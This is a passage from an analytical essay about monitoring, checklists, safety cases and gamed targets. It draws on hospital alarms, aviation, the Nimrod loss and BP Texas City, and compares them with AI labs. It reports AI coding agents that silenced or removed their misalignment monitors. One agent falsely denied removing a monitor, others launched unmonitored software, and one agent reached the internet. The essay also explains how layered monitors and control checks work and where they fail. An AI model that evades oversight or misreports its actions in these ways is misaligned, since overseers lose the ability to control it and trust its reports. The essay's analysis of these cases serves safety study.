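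This separation is easy to get wrong. OpenAI accidentally let graders see the chain of thought during some of its training of recent models, but presented evidence that this had not made those models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly supported that conclusion. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also found that reinforcement learning at the current scale did not appear to weaken monitoring much. Concealment therefore seems to depend on how strongly training rewards it, and a brief accident applies much less pressure than the deliberate penalty in the 2025 experiments.

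Hiding the reasoning from graders may not remove the pressure entirely. If developers discard every version of a model that sets off the monitor, they still favour versions whose reasoning does not reveal a problem.

### The monitors that OpenAI's agents weakened

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring during routine coding, not during a hacking test.

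The first case, which Zorz (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, dates from October 3. A researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback on Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post messages there while searching. The misalignment monitor in the agent's pipeline later stalled. The agent first reasoned that the instruction did not apply to automatic safety alerts, but then decided that it did and switched them off. The monitor kept recording its findings, but its alerts no longer reached anyone.

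OpenAI discovered the second case on October 6. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a program's monitor while adapting the program to match an existing example, even though another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent falsely said it had not.

OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring turned off, though the agent itself was still monitored.

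OpenAI says it does not yet have "a satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes the two possibilities the company is considering: the agents follow instructions too zealously, or they tend to evade monitoring in particular. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the cases could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pushed too hard on a task without a harmful aim.

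Some of the evidence supports the benign reading, that the agents were overzealous. Both had ordinary coding work to finish, and each took a routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitor. But the first had already recognized that its instruction did not cover safety alerts, and the second gave a false answer to a direct question. Excessive zeal does not easily explain either fact. OpenAI plans to run paired evaluations, repeat the agents' decisions from the same starting points and examine the models' internal activity. One useful pair of evaluations would measure how often an agent removes a monitor and how often it removes an ordinary component that is equally in the way.

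Clearer instructions might fix a misreading but would do little about a tendency to avoid being watched. Under either explanation, people could believe a monitor was protecting them when it was not. OpenAI has reported no harm to outsiders from these cases.

### Raising thresholds without missing emergencies

Hospitals have reduced alarms by changing the settings. Whalen and colleagues (2014) report that audible alarms on one Boston heart unit fell by 89% after staff changed the default limits and removed alerts that needed no response. The study compared a single unit before and after, so it is weak evidence about patient safety, but it shows how many of the alarms were unnecessary.

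Drew and colleagues' hospital in San Francisco silenced its alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm. The rhythm needs no treatment, and 94.8% of the alarms for it were false. The team expected the change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. That is only about 1% of the total, so a hospital would need many such changes to make a unit noticeably quieter.

Some settings also have to suit the individual patient. One patient in the study had a persistent irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the default alarm went off above 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150. Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor should offer such a change after repeated alarms, because busy nurses forget to make it.

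A threshold can also be set too high. If the monitor had waited until ventricular tachycardia lasted 10 seconds, it would have raised 85% fewer true alarms for that rhythm. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed even more, but Drew and colleagues rejected that limit because every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest.

An AI developer can reduce this trade-off by checking alerts in stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI accepts false alarms from its first layer, which uses the least computing power, in order to miss less, and then uses more computing power to examine what that layer flags. Suppose a second check keeps 95% of the nine real alerts in the earlier example and dismisses 95% of the 1,000 false ones. People would receive about 59 alerts, and roughly one in seven would be real.

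That calculation assumes that the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first. A reader of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI's account of its earlier system, asked why a model that had begun to scheme would report itself to the company. Using the same model as both agent and monitor risks a common-cause failure, in which a single flaw affects both.

OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that its first layer clears for further review. In the example, the monitor misses one harmful action per million, and the sample would have a 5% chance of including it. Over 100 million actions, the sample would include about five of the 100 missed actions, enough to show that the monitor misses some harmful actions if the second review identifies them. The sample is therefore more useful for measuring how well the monitor works than for stopping a particular incident.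 OpenAI's most sensitive work, including its largest training runs, goes straight to the more thorough review.

### Giving each alert an owner

An alert needs a specific person who must answer it and has the authority to act. OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach were delivered, but no one answered them. The September guidelines recommend a priority alert that contacts someone on call and automatically pauses the affected run. The pause gives that person time to think, but it also means that every false alarm interrupts work, so automatic pausing requires a low false-alarm rate.

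When an OpenAI model reached the internet in September, a person began reviewing the alert while the training run was still under way, Business Today reports. This is encouraging, but one success reported by the company does not show how reliably people respond to alerts. There is also no good comparison between organizations that name an owner for each alert and those that do not.

The severity rating also determines who hears about a problem and when. OpenAI immediately pages its security team only for cases in its highest category. This limits false alarms, but it could delay the response to an agent that is weakening the monitor itself. OpenAI gave neither October case the highest rating, and no automatic system stopped either run.

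### Checking that the monitor is running

Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm is broken. In the hospital, the bedside monitor partly solves this problem. If electrical noise prevents it from checking a patient's heart rhythm, it sounds a continuous foghorn tone, so staff do not take the absence of an alarm to mean the patient is safe.

But a monitor cannot alert staff to a fault it does not detect, and its features do not help if nobody turns them on. At the hospital in San Francisco, nurses had to turn on a special setting for patients with pacemakers, and Drew and colleagues found it on for only a third of them. OpenAI had a larger gap in July 2026. It has acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during the evaluation in which the attack on Hugging Face began.

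Software engineers often have a monitor send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to a second system that raises an alarm when the signal stops. That would catch the removal of a monitor, provided that the second system was set up to expect its signal. It would not have caught the October 3 problem, when the monitor was still running but its alerts reached nobody. To find that kind of fault, an organization has to create a harmless test event and confirm that the responsible person receives the alert. Regular tests would also give that person some of the practice that Bainbridge thought automation takes away.

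OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current activity among the company's tests. OpenAI has also instructed Auto-Review, the AI system that checks what its coding agents do, to block attempts to disable monitoring. Auto-Review was already supposed to stop agents from getting around security measures, so the change Zorz describes is more a clarification of its instructions than a new safeguard. Under OpenAI's other plan, which would change more, every category of work would need a safety case for its monitoring, and a system would automatically shut down any work that fell short.

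Such a rule closes the gap left by agents that launch unmonitored software, but it also means a fault in the monitor can stop legitimate work. That gives people and agents a reason to disable or bypass the monitor. The October 3 agent silenced the alerts of a stalled monitor while dealing with it. The rule is safer if the people and agents doing the work cannot change the monitor, and if someone else is on call to repair it quickly.

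## Checklists and safety documents that replace the work they record

Between October 2007 and September 2008, eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania, tried a 19-item surgical checklist. The team goes through it aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm who the patient is and ask about allergies and likely blood loss. Just before the first cut, they introduce themselves, agree on the procedure and the site, and raise any concerns. Before the patient leaves the room, they count the instruments and discuss recovery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

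A much larger study found little change in deaths or complications after hospitals adopted surgical checklists. David Urbach and his colleagues (2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months afterwards. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%.

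### Why the two results differ

The first study's weak design may explain why it found such a large effect. It had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved during the year would have looked like an effect of the checklist. The staff also knew that researchers were watching them. But weak design doesn't easily explain why Urbach's study found such a small effect. That study made the same before-and-after comparison, so a general improvement in surgery would have made the checklist look better there too.

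The findings of Urbach's team also allow for a small benefit from the checklist. They estimated the odds of death at 0.91 times the earlier level, with an uncertainty range of 0.80 to 1.03. That range rules out anything close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported, but it includes a 10% reduction. If the small drop was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths over those 106,000 operations.

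The best evidence that the checklist can work comes from a 2015 trial by Haugen and colleagues, who introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this decrease was not statistically significant.

The other explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the form without having the conversation. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued this in an editorial published with Urbach's study. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014), which Urbach co-wrote, provides evidence for it. Most of the 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists interviewed said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it was not.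 One Ontario surgeon thought nurses had a reason to do so, because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. A surgeon in British Columbia said many people were "just going through the motions".

Only 22 of the 607 physicians invited took part, so the interviews can't show how common this was. But Gagliardi and colleagues also cite several studies in which recorded use of the checklist was well above observed use. Ontario hospitals had to publish their rate of use, which gave everyone another reason to mark the checklist as done.

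### How hospitals introduced the checklist

In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local team and began with one to four operating rooms. The researchers visited every site and supplied a training video. Many of the Canadians Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed had learned about the checklist from a letter or memo, with little training and no time for a trial run. One nurse said that starting in five surgical services at once was extremely overwhelming.

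The hospitals had also rewritten the checklist to suit existing habits. Some changed who had to be present for each part and where staff completed it, so the whole team might never discuss the patient together. Smaller hospitals tended to drop the introductions, although nobody had established which items a hospital could safely drop. These changes made the checklist easier to complete by removing the part that took the most effort, which may also have been what prevented harm.

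A programme in South Carolina put more work into preparing staff. Haynes et al. (2017) found that the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, while the rate at 44 other hospitals went from 3.50% to 3.71%. Hospitals chose whether to take part, so the 14 may have been better at improving care in general, but the comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study.

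Comparing complete checklists with incomplete ones within a hospital is a less reliable way to tell whether checklists save lives. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, a Brazilian study, linked adherence with fewer deaths. But teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger, so that danger may explain the additional deaths, rather than the skipped items.

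None of these studies suggests that careless use of a checklist raises the overall death rate, but it can still harm a particular patient. If the checklist falsely records that the patient has had the antibiotic, an anaesthetist who would otherwise have checked may not do so, and the false entry will have induced the failure.

### Answering without looking

On August 31, 1988, the crew of Delta Flight 1141 went through a checklist before taking off from Dallas-Fort Worth. When the flight engineer read out the item for the flaps, which give the wings extra lift at low speed, the first officer gave the expected reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", but the flaps were not extended. A warning that should have alerted the crew also failed to sound. The aircraft crashed just after takeoff, and 14 people died.

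*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a 1990 NASA report by the human-factors researchers Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener, describes how pilots can complete a checklist without doing the checks. On a normal flight, one pilot reads an item and the other looks at the control and states its setting. The setting is nearly always right, so the reply is nearly always the same, and after thousands of repetitions a pilot can give it without looking. Some pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it in the right one because they expected it to be there.

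Degani and Wiener recommended that pilots state the actual setting while touching the control, instead of answering "set" or "checked". The first officer on Flight 1141 stated a setting, but it was the one he always gave. A specific answer therefore helps only if the person has to read it from the instrument. On a safety form for an AI training run, the question "Is monitoring on?" has the same weakness, because the answer will be "yes" every time. A question about the time and result of the latest test alert would be harder to answer from habit.

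The Delta crew would probably have forgotten the flaps without a checklist too, and nobody would have asked about them. But when one crew member replied to the checklist's flaps item, the others could assume that somebody had just looked, so they had less reason to look themselves.

### Safety work and the safety of work

The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan describe the gap between a record and what it is supposed to represent more generally in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019). They define *safety work* as the activities an organization carries out in the name of safety, such as audits, training, risk assessments and meetings. The *safety of work* is how well the organization prevents harm in its actual operations. Organizations also do safety work for reasons other than preventing harm, though people often assume that more safety work makes operations safer.

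Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds. Social safety work reassures people in the organization that it cares about safety. Demonstrated safety work shows regulators, customers and other outsiders that the organization is meeting its obligations. Administrative safety work creates and maintains rules and procedures. Physical safety work changes the workplace, for example by putting a guard on a machine. Only physical safety work acts directly on the danger. The other three may help indirectly, but an organization can need them even when they don't make anyone safer. For example, a company that can't satisfy its regulator may have to close, regardless of its accident record.

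Safety work that contributes nothing to the safety of operations is what Rae, Provan and two colleagues called *safety clutter* in a 2018 paper of that name. They describe three ways in which it builds up:

- Duplication occurs when several activities serve the same purpose, such as two risk assessments for one job because the client and the contractor each require their own.
- Generalization occurs when a company applies a measure that suits one kind of work to everything, so that office staff complete a form written for a construction site.
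- Over-specification occurs when a rule fixes details that have no bearing on the danger, and people then spend effort complying with the details.

Adding a task is much easier than removing one. After an accident, managers can show they have responded by adding a form, and few people will argue against it. Anyone who proposes abolishing a form has to show that it does no good, and may be blamed if an accident follows. The time employees spend on the form does not appear in anyone's budget, and each of them may lose only ten minutes a week. If 500 employees spend that long on a useless form, they lose about 4,300 hours a year in total.

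Clutter can cause people to miss hazards as well as waste their time. A worker who signs five irrelevant forms a day may sign the sixth without reading it, as developers do with an AI agent's approval requests, and miss a warning about a live cable.

The 2018 paper relies on argument and examples, so it doesn't establish how much of an organization's safety work is clutter or how many accidents clutter causes. Clutter can also be hard to recognize, because a report that no engineer reads may be the only way for an outside investigator to find out what the company knew. Rae and Provan argue that completing paperwork is not evidence that the work is safe, but they do not argue that paperwork is worthless.

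### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe in a compartment beside one of the tanks. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, traced the danger to decades-old design decisions.

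The Nimrod had a safety case, which was supposed to find dangers of this kind. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it between 2001 and 2005 for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. When they wrote the safety case, they were just documenting what they already believed.

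This assumption affected every stage. BAE Systems handed over the work with about 40% of the hazards still open and 30% unclassified, and did not make those gaps clear to its customer. The project team accepted the work without proper scrutiny, and QinetiQ did not provide the independent check it was supposed to. The analysis had identified the compartment where the fire probably began as a possible fire zone, but the people assessing it wrongly judged the danger acceptable.

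Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. By the counterfactual test, the actual safety case was mainly a weak measure, because the hot pipe would have been next to the fuel even without it. It would have induced the accident only if someone who trusted it would otherwise have looked for the danger, which is plausible but harder to prove. For instance, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, when the safety case was in its final stages. Haddon-Cave thought the burst should have been taken as a warning, but the nearly finished safety case may have given the people responsible less reason to question the design.

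He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have them written by people who knew the aircraft and would use the document, and call them "risk cases". The new name addresses a real problem, because someone asked to prove that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer and one of Dulac's co-authors, made this objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases and suggested that analysts try instead to show how the system could be unsafe. She also pointed out that most writing on safety cases explains how to prepare one but gives no data on whether they prevent accidents.

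### Safety cases before AI training

On September 28, 2026, eight days after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

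Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that as models become more capable, developers need to be able to explain why their systems are safe enough. A safety case has to state the claim, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them, so critics have something specific to challenge. A list of test results is not enough, because it leaves readers to work out what the results imply. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, add that writing a safety case can help a developer carry out the plans in its safety framework.

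Writing a safety case also helps researchers while they are still working on it. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the researcher Joshua Clymer expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking. He gives the example of a fault that is too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to appear after release. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test runs without a serious failure. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the usual 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests). If customers then use the model a million times a day, that rate would produce 300 serious failures a day. Anyone who has to argue from the test results that the model is safe will run into this problem, which is easy to miss in a table showing no failures.

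The same discussion includes Leveson's worry that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages motivated reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines contain some protection against this. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training") that another member of the team would write a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The team responsible for the training run would have to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. If someone later found a problem that undermined the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would have a plan ready for pausing every affected run.

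A dissent of this kind would have helped the Nimrod safety case, since even its independent adviser did not challenge the basic assumption. But a dissent can also become a formality. If the person who writes it depends on the training team for promotion, or has only a day to read six months of work, it may contain only objections that the team can easily answer. OpenAI could check for this by counting how often a dissent delays or changes a training run.

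Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full adoption would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but doubts that it would provide an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to board members and technical staff, because the reviewers OpenAI names are all at one level of management. He is also uneasy about what he calls "the enumeration pattern", which presumably means listing risks one at a time. A list can include only dangers someone has thought of, and on the Nimrod even a listed danger was wrongly assessed.

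*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context. But a system in training keeps changing in a way that an aircraft in service does not, so an argument that was sound on the first day may describe a model that no longer exists a month later. Requiring documentation before a run continues, and not only before it starts, partly solves this. It also means writing and reviewing the document repeatedly, and repetition led the pilots to answer without looking.

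Lack of time may be the greatest obstacle to careful safety work. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and published an essay about it in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames culture more than missing rules and thinks rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. In a 2026 experiment, a safety document changed testing less than a designated lead did. Bad test results can stop a product at OpenAI, which canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests showed more deception than in its predecessor. But that decision followed from the tests, so it doesn't show whether a written safety case would have stopped the release.

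### Hazard analyses drafted by AI

Safety cases depend on a hazard analysis, a systematic account of what could go wrong and how badly. Engineers have begun to let AI models write the first draft. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that this can make the final analysis worse, even if everything in the draft is correct. Siddique's example is a robot that looks after elderly people at home. An AI model might produce a sensible list of mechanical failures and collisions but leave out the ways someone with dementia could misunderstand the robot. An engineer who starts from that list will find it easier to add another kind of collision than to think of a different type of danger.

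Siddique describes four effects and gives each an illustrative value:

| Effect of starting from an AI draft | Assumed share that remains |
|---|---|
| The draft sets the terms in which the engineer thinks about hazards | 80% of possible hazards still within reach |
| Checking the draft takes up most of the effort | 30% of effort left for looking beyond it |
| The engineer doubts findings that the AI did not make | 70% of those findings kept |
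| Managers shorten the schedule because the draft was quick | 60% of the original time |

In one example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and an AI finds 65%. If the engineer reviews the AI's draft instead, four factors reduce their usual ability to find what the AI missed to about 10% (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6). The engineer then finds only about 9% of the 35% of hazards that the AI missed, so together they find 68%, less than the engineer would have found alone.

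These percentages are theoretical. Siddique states that nobody has measured the four values in safety engineering, and he calls for experiments to do so. He believes the general conclusions hold for a wide range of values, but some of his comparisons depend heavily on his inputs. In one of the alternatives he prefers, the engineer completes an analysis first and then asks the AI to find gaps. He calculates that this would find 90% of hazards, but he assumes that the engineer's time isn't cut, although he says managers may shorten this stage too. With no cut, his formulas give 90% for working first and 70% for reviewing a draft. With a 40% cut in both cases, they give about 67% and 68%. In his model, working first therefore finds more hazards only if managers leave enough time for it.

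Siddique credits 88% to a method in which people and the AI work separately and then combine their findings, but comparing this with the 68% is also not quite fair, because the 88% assumes three engineers and the 68% assumes one reviewer. He also reports that reviewing a draft does no harm once the AI finds at least 74% of hazards. His own formula puts that threshold at about 84%, which would make the AI nearly as good as the engineer. A model that good would remove the problem in his example, though an engineer who relied on it would still have trouble noticing what it missed.

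The measurements come from other studies that Siddique cites. In one, four leading language models analysed hazards in industrial processes, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they produced made sense. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 identified. Both studies tested models older than those available now, and they measured the quality of the AI's output, not its effect on the engineer. In an experiment with 758 consultants, those who used AI on a task beyond its abilities did worse by 19 percentage points than those who worked without it. The task was not a hazard analysis, so the experiment supports Siddique's general idea but doesn't confirm any of his numbers.

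OpenAI's guidelines recommend using agents to find and repair faulty training environments, alongside manual review. Reviewers who start from the agents' list of faults would be in much the same position as Siddique's engineer. To avoid this, they could examine a random selection of environments before seeing the list, then compare their findings with it. Any faults that only the reviewers found would also show what the agents tend to miss.

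## Targets and risk thresholds that invite gaming

In the early 2000s, ambulance services in England had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). At one service, recorded response times clustered just under eight minutes and dropped sharply just above it, although there is no reason for real journey times to follow that pattern. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. Services also started the clock at different points, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

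The target also did some good. Before the government began publishing ratings that depended on it, some services reached only about 40% of these calls in time. Afterwards, even the worst reached nearly 70%. Altered records may explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

### Goodhart's law and divided effort

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A recorded ambulance time of seven minutes was reliable when nobody gained by misreporting it, but once a manager's job depends on the record, someone may have started the clock late. Strathern's wording is a little too strong, since the English ambulance times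 still carried some information. A measure becomes less reliable as a target the more easily people can improve it without doing the work.

People can also do harm by pursuing a target honestly. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a mathematical model of an employee who divides effort between tasks. If the employer can measure only one of two tasks, a bonus for that task draws effort away from the other. The best bonus for the measured task is

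Bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer. C₁₂ describes how much harder work on one task makes it to do more of the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the employee does more of it. The term r is the employee's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement. In the top line, the employer has to subtract the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus displaces. If that work is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero, and a fixed salary does better, provided that the employee does some of the unmeasured work without extra pay.

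Suppose an engineer at an AI company divides a 40-hour week among launching a product quickly, improving its score on a safety test, and looking for dangers that no test covers. An hour spent on the score prevents one unit of harm, and an hour spent looking for other dangers prevents two.

| What the company rewards | Hours on speed | Hours on measured safety | Hours on unmeasured safety | Harm prevented |
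|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 24 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| The safety score | 18 | 16 | 6 | 28 |
| The safety score and the launch date | 24 | 14 | 2 | 18 |

In this example, rewarding only the score does good because the engineer takes most of the extra hours from time spent on speed. If the company also rewards an early launch, the engineer has to take those hours from safety work that the score doesn't measure. The engineer then spends 75% more time on the score but prevents 25% less harm, and a manager who sees only the score and the launch date will think that everything has improved. These numbers are invented, but any safety target raises the question of which work people will drop to meet it.

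Holmström and Milgrom suggest weakening the reward, or putting the measured and unmeasured tasks in separate jobs so that workers can't earn a bonus for one by taking time from the other.

### Low injury rates and the Texas City explosion

Many companies reward low injury rates, which employees can achieve by having fewer accidents or by reporting fewer. Glenn Pransky and colleagues (1999) surveyed 98 workers at three American industrial sites whose managers aimed for zero reported injuries. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties because of one. Some feared reprisals, and others thought pain was a normal part of the job. Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical records. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left 81%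 of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for those with a good one.

Neither of these studies isolates the effect of a reward. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies that had tested whether incentive programmes reduce reporting. Neither found that they do, but several experts told the office that programmes tied to injury rates probably discourage reports. Under-reporting is well established, but it is unclear how much of it is due to rewards.

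An accurate injury rate can mislead as well. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's low rate of personal injuries had given BP a misleading picture of its safety. That rate mostly reflects falls, cuts and similar accidents. It is a poor measure of the risk from worn-out equipment, faulty level gauges or dangerous start-up procedures, which can persist for years before they hurt anyone and then kill many people at once. The site's bonus plan gave more weight to cost than to safety, and measured safety by the injury rate.

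Cost-cutting and poor maintenance also contributed to the explosion. A separate panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refining processes were acceptably safe. The improving rates helped cause the explosion if they kept BP's managers from examining those processes more closely.

### When a company pays for what it finds

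Unlike most targets, a risk threshold for dangerous capability can make a company want a low score, because a high score may require it to stop work.

Suppose a company must pause if its tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company's expected cost is

Expected cost = K + qsP + q(1 − s)H

K is the cost of testing, and P is the cost of a pause. q is the chance that the model is over the threshold, and s is the chance that the tests reveal it if so. H is the loss the company itself would expect from unknowingly releasing a dangerous model, which excludes most of the harm to other people.

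Let q be 20%, P $100 million and H $40 million. Quick tests cost $1 million and find 30% of the models that are over the threshold, while thorough tests cost $5 million and find 90%. The expected cost is $12.6 million with quick tests and $23.8 million with thorough ones, so the company saves about $11 million by choosing quick tests. It would save about $7 million even if both kinds of test cost the same, because under the commitment, finding a model over the threshold costs the company more than missing one. Thorough testing would be cheaper only if H rose above about $133 million, perhaps because courts would hold the company liable.

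The result changes if the company must pause *unless* it has adequate evidence that the model is safe. Quick tests can't provide that evidence, so the company would have to pause, at a total cost of $101 million. If thorough tests always clear a safe model, their expected cost is still $23.8 million, so testing thoroughly now saves the company about $77 million.

| The company must pause if | Quick tests | Thorough tests |
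|---|---|---|
| Tests show that the model is dangerous | $12.6 million | $23.8 million |
| Evidence that it is safe is inadequate | $101 million | $23.8 million |

In practice, even thorough tests may not give a clear result. If half of the safe models still fail to get one, the cost of thorough testing rises to $63.8 million. Thorough testing remains the better choice until about 96% of safe models get no clear result, at which point the company will pause almost regardless of what it does. Somebody also has to decide what evidence is adequate, and if the company decides, it gains from accepting weak evidence even though it no longer gains from avoiding evidence.

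### Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds

Anthropic has tried a version of the evidence rule. Until October 2024, it relied on tests specified in advance. It then began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its capability thresholds, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which are aimed mainly at the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that the company could no longer make a good enough case that this risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that required safeguards only after proof of danger might therefore not have taken effect.

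Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, thinks the old version produced real improvements. He believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, without something like the policy. That work required help from many teams with other priorities, and a publicly declared goal made it easier to get.

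But he also describes a problem much like the one in Holmström and Milgrom's model. Anthropic's security work concentrated on preventing theft of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and especially on limiting how much data could leave its network. Karnofsky worries that this led the company to neglect less glamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of threats. The testing schedule had a similar effect. Anthropic originally required comprehensive assessments every three months, then found that teams were running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones and better methods. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024.

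The next level of safeguards was much harder to reach. People at Anthropic understood it to require protection against government-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought models might cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without a pause that could last for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

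Karnofsky's account is good evidence of pressure but not of gaming. He had a reason to make the old policy look bad, because he was defending its replacement, but he was also admitting something uncomfortable about his employer's risk assessments. His account also shows the limits of the evidence rule, because Anthropic already had one and the pressure moved to the judgement of whether the evidence was good enough.

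### The end of the pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and withdrew its general pledge to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Models had come close enough to thresholds that it was unclear whether they had crossed them, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to satisfy, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

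The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires regular Risk Reports on the company's models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided there is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk. A revision in April added that the company may consider pausing in other situations.

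Critics regard the change as a broken promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another objection is that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding pledge, but replies that his earlier writing on such commitments discussed escape clauses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless.

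The pledge was always conditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, traces an exception back to the policy's first version in 2023. The exception originally applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

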